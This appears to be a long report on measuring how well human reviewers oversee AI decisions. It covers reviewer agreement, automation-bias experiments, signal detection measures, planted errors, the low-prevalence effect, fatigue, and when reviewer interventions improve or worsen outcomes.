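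For yes-or-no verdicts, repeats show how much of the disagreement between two reviewers is plain unsteadiness. Suppose each reviewer gives the same verdict again on 90% of repeated cases, and the two agree with each other on 80%. If all the verdicts are independent of one another, then of the 20 percentage points of disagreement, 10 come from unsteadiness and 10 from lasting differences in how the two judge. More training on the written standard might reduce the lasting differences. It would do less for a reviewer who is tired by four o'clock. (If reviewers remember their first answers, the 90% is too high and the share due to unsteadiness is too low.)

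### Noise audits

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein popularised a version of this test for whole professions in their book *Noise* (2021). In a noise audit, an organisation gives many of its professionals the same written cases, and each works alone. The auditors then measure how far apart the answers are, which they can do without knowing the right answer.

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. Its executives expected that two underwriters pricing the same risk would typically differ by about 10% of their average price. The median difference was 55%, roughly the gap between quotes of $10,000 and $17,600. For employees who value claims, the median difference was 43%. The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was about seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by nearly four.

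This variation has three parts, and the same breakdown applies fairly well to overseers of AI. Some reviewers flag more cases than others overall. Some are strict about particular things, such as missing payslips, and relaxed about the rest. The same reviewer may also decide differently on another day, which the repeated cases reveal. If most of the variation is of the first kind, an office can show reviewers their own flag rates next to everyone else's, which takes little effort.

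None of these professionals was checking an AI system, and people have less at stake in written cases than in real ones. The gap between 10% and 55% is still a good reason not to rely on managers' impressions of how consistent their staff are.

### Showing the AI's verdict to some reviewers and not others

The most informative version of the test randomly assigns reviewers to see or not see the AI system's verdict. The difference in how often the two groups agree with the verdict measures how much seeing it influences reviewers. This comparison needs no reference answers, but measuring the harm from that influence does, because it requires comparing the two groups' accuracy on the cases the AI system got wrong.

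Lane and colleagues, a team led from Harvard Business School, ran an experiment of this kind at MIT Solve. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 health challenge and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, screen them. It passed 20 and failed 28. Then 228 people screened applications, including 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 others who were mostly undergraduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, or the verdict with written reasons. The table shows how often the screeners agreed with GPT-4.

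| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown | Verdict and reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 said fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Seeing GPT-4's verdict alone moved screeners 19 percentage points toward it, and seeing its reasons as well moved them 21 points. The effect was much larger when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application, mainly because unaided screeners rejected fewer applications than GPT-4 and so had further to move.

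An ordinary agreement test could easily have missed this. Suppose the screeners split the same way on every application GPT-4 failed. With GPT-4's verdict hidden, 38% of them would fail a given application, and two randomly chosen screeners would agree 53% of the time. With the verdict and reasons on screen, 65% would fail it, and two screeners would agree 55% of the time. Agreement barely changes, even though the majority switches from passing the application to failing it.

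A strong pull isn't necessarily harmful, since the AI may be pulling people towards better decisions. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions, and its abstract reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. The written reasons made people comply more but did not improve their decisions, and they may have led screeners to reject more unconventional applications with high potential. A later press account, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, goes further, saying that explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. It also calls all 228 evaluators experienced, which seems inconsistent with the inclusion of undergraduates.

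Seeing the harm requires cases with a known answer, and medicine has more of those. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in writing. The patients, based on 45 real hospital cases, had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. Several physicians had reviewed the records to establish the diagnoses. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition.

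The researchers randomly assigned 125 of the clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld the faulty predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. It also withheld a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect filter. On the affected conditions, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the faulty predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered only part of that loss.

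So wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. For anyone designing a blinded test, the incomplete recovery is the more useful finding. Clinicians who knew that the AI's output was being withheld still behaved differently than they had without the AI, and in particular they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Leaving an empty box where the AI's verdict usually appears may therefore change reviewers' verdicts, so it's safer to remove the box.

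The study has two weaknesses. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with no AI. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two groups of clinicians much better. Also, the researchers registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as the main outcome, but the body of the paper reports treatments and leaves diagnoses to an appendix. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check it against the registered plan.

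A test with so many AI errors is efficient but unlike ordinary work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with a more realistic error rate, in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without an AI system's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

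In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without help. In the other 12, a right diagnosis became a wrong one. Without the unassisted readings for comparison, all 93 would look like automation bias. Counting only the changes from right to wrong is the stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed, and the paper puts this harm at 0.2% of all assisted readings.

That figure is so small mostly because the AI was seldom wrong. The pathologists' unassisted diagnosis was right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, namely the 12 that changed and the 27 in which they didn't follow the AI. So when the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right, the pathologist switched at least 31% of the time (12 of 39). This 31% is the relevant number for judging whether pathologists are a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, while the 0.2% is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to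 use the system, along with the diagnoses that the AI improved, which were more numerous.

Older studies found bigger effects under harsher conditions. In the 2023 mammogram study that the EDPS describes, radiologists received suggestions from a fake AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the first 10 suggestions were always right, to build the radiologists' trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These results show how people can perform when someone sets out to mislead them, and are a poor guide to how they would perform with a tool that errs one time in fifty.

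Asking an AI system to explain itself doesn't seem to stop biased advice from misleading reviewers. In a randomised study by Jabbour's group, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone. Whether or not it improves accuracy, having the reviewer go first is useful for measurement because it leaves a record of the unaided verdict.

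### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each is right about a yes-or-no question with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and each is independently right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This is 0.82 whether a is 0.9 or 0.1, so reviewers who are right 90% of the time agree exactly as often as reviewers who are wrong 90% of the time. Two reviewers who have both misread the policy could therefore agree on most cases and be wrong on most of them without knowing it.

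The agreement rate can be used to calculate reviewers' accuracy only if their mistakes are independent, and they usually aren't. If they were, 82% agreement between two equally accurate reviewers would mean that each was right either 90% or 10% of the time, and 10% is unlikely. But two reviewers who approve whatever the AI system decided agree every time and catch none of its mistakes.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because some cases mislead almost everybody. Suppose two reviewers are each right 99% of the time on nine tenths of the caseload, but only 10% of the time on the remaining tenth, perhaps because those files contain a convincing forged document. Each reviewer's overall accuracy is 90%, but they agree on 96% of cases, and putting that figure into the formula would give an accuracy of 98%. Blinding can't fix this, because both reviewers made their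 mistakes alone and in good faith.

### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

With three or more reviewers, it's possible to do better than guess. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates from nothing but the pattern of verdicts. It is a latent-class model, which means that it treats the true answer to each case as a category that nobody observes directly. The calculation goes round in a loop:

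1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Score every reviewer against the provisional answers, keeping separate error rates for each kind of case.
3. Use those error rates to work out how probable each answer is for each case, so that the verdicts of reviewers who scored well count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

A simplified version shows why this can work at all. Assume that each reviewer is equally accurate on the AI's right and wrong decisions, and define a reviewer's margin as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that 90% accuracy is a margin of 0.8 and coin-tossing is a margin of 0. For two independent reviewers, a little algebra gives

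2 × agreement − 1 = first margin × second margin

In an example with three reviewers, E and F agree on 74% of cases, E and G on 66%, and F and G on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve E and dividing by the one that doesn't gives E's margin squared, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. E's margin is therefore 0.8, and E is right 90% of the time. The same steps, which don't require knowing any of the right answers, give 80% for F and 70% for G.

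A margin of −0.8 also squares to 0.64, so the data fit equally well if the three reviewers are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume that the reviewers are mostly right.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent: once the true answer is fixed, one reviewer's mistake on a case makes another's no more likely. Suppose F and G stop reading and copy an AI system that is right 80% of the time, while E carries on as before. F and G now agree on everything, and each agrees with E on 74% of cases. The same arithmetic gives F and G an estimated accuracy of 100% and lowers E's to 74%, so the only reviewer still reading the cases ranks last.

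With three reviewers and yes-or-no verdicts, the data can't show whether this has happened. The full model has seven unknowns (how common errors are, plus two error rates per reviewer), and three reviewers' verdicts supply exactly seven independent numbers, so none are left to test the assumption. More reviewers allow some checking. Members of an oversight team normally all look at the same AI verdict, so it is sensible to apply the method only to verdicts from the strict form of the test and to check the estimates against some cases with known answers, such as planted errors.

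### When disagreement is information

Some researchers think it is often a mistake to treat disagreement as a defect, as this report has so far. On their view, sometimes called perspectivism, people who disagree about whether a joke is hateful may be telling us something true about the joke. Suppose an AI moderator leaves the joke up and two of five reviewers object, both from the group the joke is about. The team's kappa is low. A manager could raise it by training those two to judge like the other three, but then no one on the team would be likely to notice the problem.

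Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count even a reviewer's settled, thoughtful differences from colleagues as noise, because an insurance customer or a defendant gets one decision and has no say in who makes it. The same reasoning applies to a benefit claimant whose claim is refused by one reviewer.

I don't think either side has to give way completely, but an office can at least use the measurements to tell which kind of disagreement it has.

 

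The simplest way to tell a real difference of opinion from inconsistent judgment is to repeat cases. Suppose two of five reviewers object to a case and three don't. If the same two object again a month later and the other three again don't, the disagreement is real, and the office should settle the standard or decide whose view counts. If the reviewers split three to two again but with different people on each side, they are judging inconsistently and there is no minority view to protect.

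Reporting agreement separately for factual and contested questions also helps. MIT Solve's staff regard three of their five screening criteria as objective, including whether the applicant has at least a prototype, and the other two as matters of opinion, including whether an application is good enough to deserve an outside reader's time. Low agreement is more worrying on the prototype question.

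High agreement on a contested question can be suspicious if reviewers have seen the AI's reasoning. Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 failed an application on objective grounds, adding written reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it. When it failed an application on subjective grounds, the reasons raised compliance by 12 percentage points over the bare verdict. The screeners became more uniform on subjective questions, where an organisation might want several opinions.

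Even a few remaining disagreements are worth reading one by one. Zavattari and colleagues read theirs after getting kappas above 0.9, and found that every one involved a clarifying question in which the agent offered the user an option that made no sense. Their rule had no category for that fault, and they propose adding one in the next version.

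## How is a reviewer's ability to catch AI errors measured?

Agreement tests can't show whether reviewers catch the AI system's errors, so an office also needs some cases with known answers. The office can use them to calculate two rates for each reviewer. The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer catches. The false intervention rate is the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer changes. In the invented caseload of 1,000 decisions, Reviewer A's rates are 70% and 4%, and Reviewer B's are 90% and 20%.

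Reviewer B catches more errors but also changes three times as many decisions. A reviewer who reversed every decision would catch 100% of errors, so a fair comparison has to measure separately how well reviewers can tell wrong decisions from right ones and how readily they intervene.

### Skill and willingness

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill at detecting errors from their readiness to intervene. Langer and colleagues call the first sensitivity and the second response bias. In their work, the signal the reviewer has to detect is an inaccurate or unfair AI output.

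The theory assumes that every decision arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong decisions arouse more on average, but the levels of suspicion overlap because some errors look fine and some correct decisions look odd. The reviewer intervenes whenever suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. A reviewer with a lower threshold catches more errors but also changes more correct decisions.

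In the usual version of the theory, suspicion follows one bell curve for right decisions and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false intervention rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false intervention rate)]

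The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right decisions from wrong ones. The value of c is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to intervene and negative if the reviewer is quick to intervene.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% |
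| z(detection rate) | 0.524 | 1.282 |
| False intervention rate | 4% | 20% |
| z(false intervention rate) | −1.751 | −0.842 |
| d′ | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.61 | −0.22 |

By this measure A and B are almost equally skilled, and A is slightly ahead. If A adopted B's threshold, A would catch about 91% of errors and wrongly change about 18% of right decisions, much like B. So their override rates, 7.3% for A and 23.5% for B, differ mostly because B is more willing to intervene. A manager who wants A to catch more errors could ask A to intervene more readily, but A would then also make more false interventions. Catching more errors without making more false interventions requires a higher d′, which might come from training, better information or more time per case.

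The 0.15 gap in d′ could also be due to chance, because with only 50 errors in the caseload, its margin of error is roughly 0.6 either way.

The formula fails when a reviewer catches every error or never intervenes wrongly, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. One common fix replaces 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. With this fix, a reviewer who approves all 1,000 decisions, including 50 errors, gets a detection rate of 1/100 and a false intervention rate of 1/1,900. The resulting d′ is about 0.95, even though the reviewer may not have opened a single file. An office should therefore always look at the two raw rates before d′.

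### What if the curves aren't equally wide?

In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested the equal-width assumption on 31 airport security screeners. The screeners judged 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. They worked normally on half of the images. On the other half, they were told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless.

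The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour, which may have biased the sample. The other 21 caught 79% of familiar items when working normally and 90% under the stricter instructions, while their false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited items about equally often in both conditions, so the instructions seem to have changed how they decided rather than how they searched. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar ones, although it should have stayed the same if it measured only skill.

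A likely reason is that some prohibited items are obvious and others are very hard to see, so suspicion varies more among bags that contain one than among harmless bags. AI errors probably vary in the same way. An alternative measure, d_a, allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false intervention rate)]

Here s is the spread of suspicion for right decisions divided by the spread for wrong ones. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. With s set to 0.6, a value from earlier baggage studies, d_a did not change significantly when the screeners became stricter. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, the average estimate of s was 0.54.

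If s is 0.6 for Reviewers A and B, d_a is 1.91 for A and 2.17 for B. B then ranks above A, the reverse of their order by d′, and this happens whenever s is below about 0.83. The gap between them is much smaller on either measure than in their override rates, but an office that ranked its staff by d′ alone could easily put the wrong person first.

The value 0.6 comes from X-ray images and may not suit loan applications. An office can estimate its own value by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict. Each confidence level serves as a possible threshold, so a yes-or-no verdict with a five-point confidence rating gives nine pairs of rates instead of one. If an office has no such ratings, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting both d′ and d_a, with s set to 0.5 for d_a.

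### What if the answers are disputed?

Signal detection theory also requires that each decision be either right or wrong and that the evaluator know which. Even a few mistakes in the reference answers can matter. Suppose the reference answers missed 10 errors among the 1,000 decisions, all of them among the 38 that A "wrongly" changed. A then caught 45 of 60 errors and wrongly changed 28 of 940 right decisions. This raises A's d′ from 2.28 to 2.56, an increase nearly twice the gap between A and B.

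When reasonable people disagree about the right answer, d′ measures how well a reviewer agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. A reviewer who disagrees after careful thought could score as low as one who reads carelessly. This is a particular problem with unfair decisions, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before errors can be counted. Excluding contested cases keeps d′ meaningful, but the result then covers only clear-cut errors.

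### Planting errors

An office can test whether a reviewer catches errors by planting some in the decisions under review, which is the surest way to know that those decisions are wrong. It should also include decisions it has carefully confirmed are right, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, show one way to make the errors realistic. Three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist wrote examples of plausible grading mistakes. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4o grade the same exercises to check that an AI system made such mistakes. Next, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed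 the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI system.

The page labelled every answer as correct or incorrect, so the errors should have been easy to fix. But when the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. (The paper's headline figure, a gap 22% larger for AI, comes from a regression, while the raw averages differ by about 14%.) When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. A test with only lenient errors would have missed this effect, so an office should plant errors in both directions and present them exactly as the AI system presents its own.

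An office could build its planted errors like this:

1. Collect real errors that came to light later, through appeals or complaints, and note how common each type is.
2. Copy old, closed files and change the names and other identifying details.
3. Get the AI system to produce the wrong decision itself where possible, for example by running an outdated version, so that its wording and scores look normal.
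4. Ask people who know the work to confirm that each decision is clearly wrong and that a careful reviewer could tell from the file.
5. Show a separate group of reviewers a mixture of planted and real errors and ask which are which. If they do better than guessing, the planted ones need more work.

The first step misses errors that nobody complained about, so the collection will over-represent errors that somebody noticed. Random audits of approved decisions can find some of the missed errors.

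Planted errors can do real damage if they are acted on after review. Using copied files helps, because no real person is waiting for the result, but the software should also stop every planted case at the end of review, whatever the reviewer decides, so that it doesn't trigger a payment or a letter. It should exclude planted cases from the statistics and from any data used to retrain the AI system. Planted cases unavoidably take up reviewers' time, which is a reason not to plant too many.

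Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 56% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 140 of 200, it narrows to between 63% and 76%. To have an 80% chance of telling a reviewer who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 80%, an office needs about 290 planted errors for each reviewer. At ten per reviewer each month, that would take more than two years.

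Small tests are especially misleading when the result is perfect. A reviewer who misses one error in seven on average still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 errors in a test. Most offices will get more useful numbers by pooling the results of a whole team. Individual results are useful mainly for spotting reviewers who miss nearly everything.

### The airport precedent

Airports have run this kind of test for many years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener catches the fake item, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require airports to use the technique. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must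 retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats, and earlier studies reported rates between about 80% and 90%. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the item's position in the bag was impossible or because the item was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected into packed bags.

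Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the test probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, since threats in unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Their data give this some support. Among the packed bags, the items screeners missed more often over a year tended to appear in images that looked more realistic, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). The scores are better for comparing screeners, because those who did well on projected threats also did well on a certification test.

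Reviewers of AI decisions could learn to recognise planted cases too. The files might all come from the same template, lack the usual correspondence or contain errors more blatant than the system ever makes. Feedback after each planted case motivates people, but it also teaches them what planted cases look like, so an office has to keep making new ones. The high airport scores have another weakness, which is that a detection rate on its own mixes skill with willingness. The screeners in Sterchi's experiment raised theirs by 11 points just by following a stricter instruction. (Whether people would do so deliberately to pass a test is a separate problem.)

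### Rare errors are easier to miss

A test that plants too many errors can overestimate a reviewer's ability to catch them, even if the errors are perfectly realistic. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was there. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for road hazards, baggage threats and signs of cancer in mammograms.

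Professionals also miss targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Screeners at the European airport caught 88% of projected threats, a miss rate of only 12%. The two screening figures come from different settings and aren't directly comparable, but it would be rash to assume that screeners stop 88% of real weapons.

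The low-prevalence effect comes mostly from people becoming less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion for reporting a target shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, while the change in d′ was small enough to be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

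The finding that d′ is unchanged when targets are rare doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. If the bell curves differ in width, as they do in baggage screening, d′ rises when people become more reluctant to report a target, even if their skill stays the same. This rise could cancel out a drop in d′ caused by a loss of skill.

A shift in the criterion alone can make a test overstate how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose Reviewer A takes a test in which half of the decisions are wrong, and sets the threshold midway between the two curves, so that c is 0. With a d′ of 2.28, A catches 87% of the errors and wrongly changes 13% of the right decisions. In the ordinary queue, where 5% of decisions are wrong, A's criterion returns to 0.61 and A catches only 70% of the errors. A manager who saw only the test results would expect A to miss 13 of every 100 errors in the queue, but A would miss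 30.

An office can limit this distortion by planting only a few errors. If a queue of 1,000 decisions already contains 50 errors, adding 10 wrong decisions raises the error rate only from 5% to 5.9%. But when the AI system is nearly always right, even a few planted errors can multiply the number that reviewers see.

Adding test items with known answers also changes how people work, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained one. When 50 extra trials with a known T were scattered among 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Adding the extra trials in a single batch, half of them with a T, worked about as well. The extra trials probably helped by making targets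 seem more common, since a later experiment suggested that feedback was not the cause.

But people mainly got better at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. When they looked for both Ts and Os, they improved at finding each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in the extra trials. In a benefits office, planting many income errors might therefore make reviewers better at catching income errors but not much better at catching mistakes about disability. Their score on planted errors would then rise without much change in how well they catch other errors.

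Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report finding anything when they were told after every case whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. Most offices can't give reviewers this feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate how reluctant reviewers are in practice.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. When people sort ambiguous items one at a time and one category becomes rare, they may start to include items in it that they would previously have left out. For example, a reviewer looking for rude chatbot replies might start to flag merely curt ones as the chatbot improves. Experiments have shown this mostly for classifying single items and less reliably for visual search, and checking an AI decision can resemble either task.

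### Long shifts and heavy caseloads

People also miss more after watching for a long time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock hand move in small jumps for two hours and reported the occasional jump of double length. They missed roughly 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and the rate rose only slightly after that.

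Reviewers' attention still drifts, even though most office work is less dull than watching a clock hand, and a reviewer can usually reread a file but can't see a jump of the hand again. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of cases. They concluded, in the words of the paper's title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering".

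Reviewers take longer when they are more careful. The screeners in Sterchi's experiment took an average of 6.8 seconds to clear a harmless bag when working normally and 11.2 seconds under the stricter instructions. In an hour of continuous work, that is about 530 bags compared with 320. If an office asks its reviewers to be more thorough without cutting their caseloads or hiring more people, the reviewers will probably return to their old level of care within weeks.

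To find out whether reviewers tire, an office can spread planted errors evenly over the day and compare detection rates early and late in the shift. One reviewer's results won't be enough. If a reviewer gets 12 planted errors in each of four parts of the day and catches 9 in the last part, the 95% confidence interval for that part's detection rate runs from about 47% to 91%. Twenty reviewers would together supply 240 errors for each part, enough to detect a drop like the one Mackworth found. The office should also record how many cases each reviewer had already handled, because fatigue may depend on workload as well as the time of day.

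### When the system itself starts to fail

Scattered planted errors test whether reviewers catch single mistakes, but not whether they notice the AI system getting worse overall. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice such a decline in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In their study, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system they had been told was 96% accurate. The system was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

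Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI system was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants were right only when they disagreed with it, and the 58% is also their detection rate. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the system's, which the researchers expected to help. In the last block, this group's accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The group's initial answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so some of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

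Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own answers had dropped faster than their trust in the system.

Real systems seldom fail so completely within 40 cases. Everyone also saw the decline in the same order, and in the last block the sound and picture came from different recordings, so it's hard to tell which problem caused the final drop. A slower decline might be even harder to notice. An office can test for this by gradually making the AI system's errors more frequent in a practice queue and counting the cases before a reviewer reports a problem.

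## How can one tell whether an intervention improved the outcome?

Reviewer A leaves more errors in the 1,000 decisions than the AI system makes alone, despite catching 70% of the system's errors and wrongly changing only 4% of its correct decisions. The AI system alone gets 50 decisions wrong. Reviewer A misses 15 of those errors and adds 38 new ones, for a total of 53. Reviewer B misses only 5 but adds 190, for a total of 195.

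| | AI alone | After Reviewer A | After Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original errors that remain | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| New errors | 0 | 38 | 190 |
| Total errors | 50 | 53 | 195 |
| Successful interventions | – | 35 of 73 | 45 of 235 |
| Intervention success rate | – | 48% | 19% |

The intervention success rate is the share of interventions that led to a better result than leaving the AI's decision alone. A's small false intervention rate causes so much damage because the AI made 950 correct decisions and only 50 wrong ones.

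A is close enough to breaking even that chance could decide the result. A succeeded in 35 of 73 interventions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 59% for the success rate. One caseload of this size therefore can't show whether A helps or harms in the long run. B's result is far too bad to be due to chance.

### The break-even rule

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false intervention rate f. The reviewer corrects a share b × d of all decisions and spoils a share (1 − b) × f. Review therefore reduces the number of errors when b × d is larger than (1 − b) × f, which rearranges to

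d / f > (1 − b) / b

With a base rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A's ratio of 70 / 4 = 17.5 falls just short of this, and B's ratio of 90 / 20 = 4.5 falls far short. A reviewer who caught every error would still do more harm than good if they wrongly changed more than about 5.3% of the correct decisions.

The required ratio rises steeply as the AI system improves. In the next table, A's two rates stay fixed and only the system's error rate changes.

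| AI error rate | Ratio needed | Errors per 1,000, AI alone | Errors per 1,000 after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 66 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 53 |
| 2% | 49 | 20 | 45 |

A company that upgrades its AI system can turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one, even if the reviewer works exactly as before. In practice, the reviewer would probably intervene less readily as errors became rarer, just as people do in visual search, and this would limit the damage.

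A would do better by intervening less. Assuming the two bell curves are equally wide, if A kept the same d′ but raised the criterion to the best point for this caseload, A would catch about 22 errors and wrongly change about 7 decisions, leaving about 35 errors in total. A manager watching only the detection rate would see it drop from 70% to 44% and think A had become careless.

All these calculations assume yes-or-no decisions. When there are more than two options, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so only errors the reviewer corrects should count as successes.

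### When a missed error costs more

The break-even rule treats all errors as equally bad. That's reasonable when each error denies a loan to an applicant who deserves it, because the harm to her is the same whether the AI system or the reviewer made the mistake. But the rule doesn't suit fraud checks on payments, where missing the AI system's error lets a thief take the money, while wrongly reversing its decision delays an honest customer by a day.

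Suppose a missed error costs k times as much as a wrongful reversal. The rule becomes

k × d / f > (1 − b) / b

Leaving aside A's salary and the delay, A is worth having if k exceeds 38 / 35, or about 1.09, so it is enough for missing an error to be 10% worse than wrongly reversing a correct decision. B is worth having only if k exceeds about 4.2, and is better than A only if k exceeds 15.2.

The same rule gives a minimum intervention success rate of 1 / (1 + k). If a missed error and a failed intervention are equally bad, at least half of the interventions have to succeed. If a missed error is four times as bad, one in five is enough. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is doing harm, and an office that hasn't chosen k can't really interpret its success rate. It should choose k before it sees the results, because moving k from 1.0 to 1.1 reverses the verdict on A.

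### The outcome nobody observes

An office has to know what would have happened without its interventions to count how many succeeded. Real records often can't show this, just as a bank that refuses someone a loan never learns whether that person would have repaid it.

Bail is the best-studied example. A judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, and an algorithm gives the judge an estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

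| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Does anyone learn how the defendant would behave if released? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes |
| Release | Detain | No |
| Detain | Release | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | No |

Only overrides towards leniency have an observable outcome. Even then, a single case is weak evidence, because a defendant with a one-in-three chance of misconduct will usually not commit any.

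*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, calls this the selective label problem. Solving it by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same risk score can make judges look worse than they are, because judges also see things that the score leaves out. If they detain people partly because of threats mentioned in the file, for example, those defendants are more dangerous than their scores suggest.

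### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

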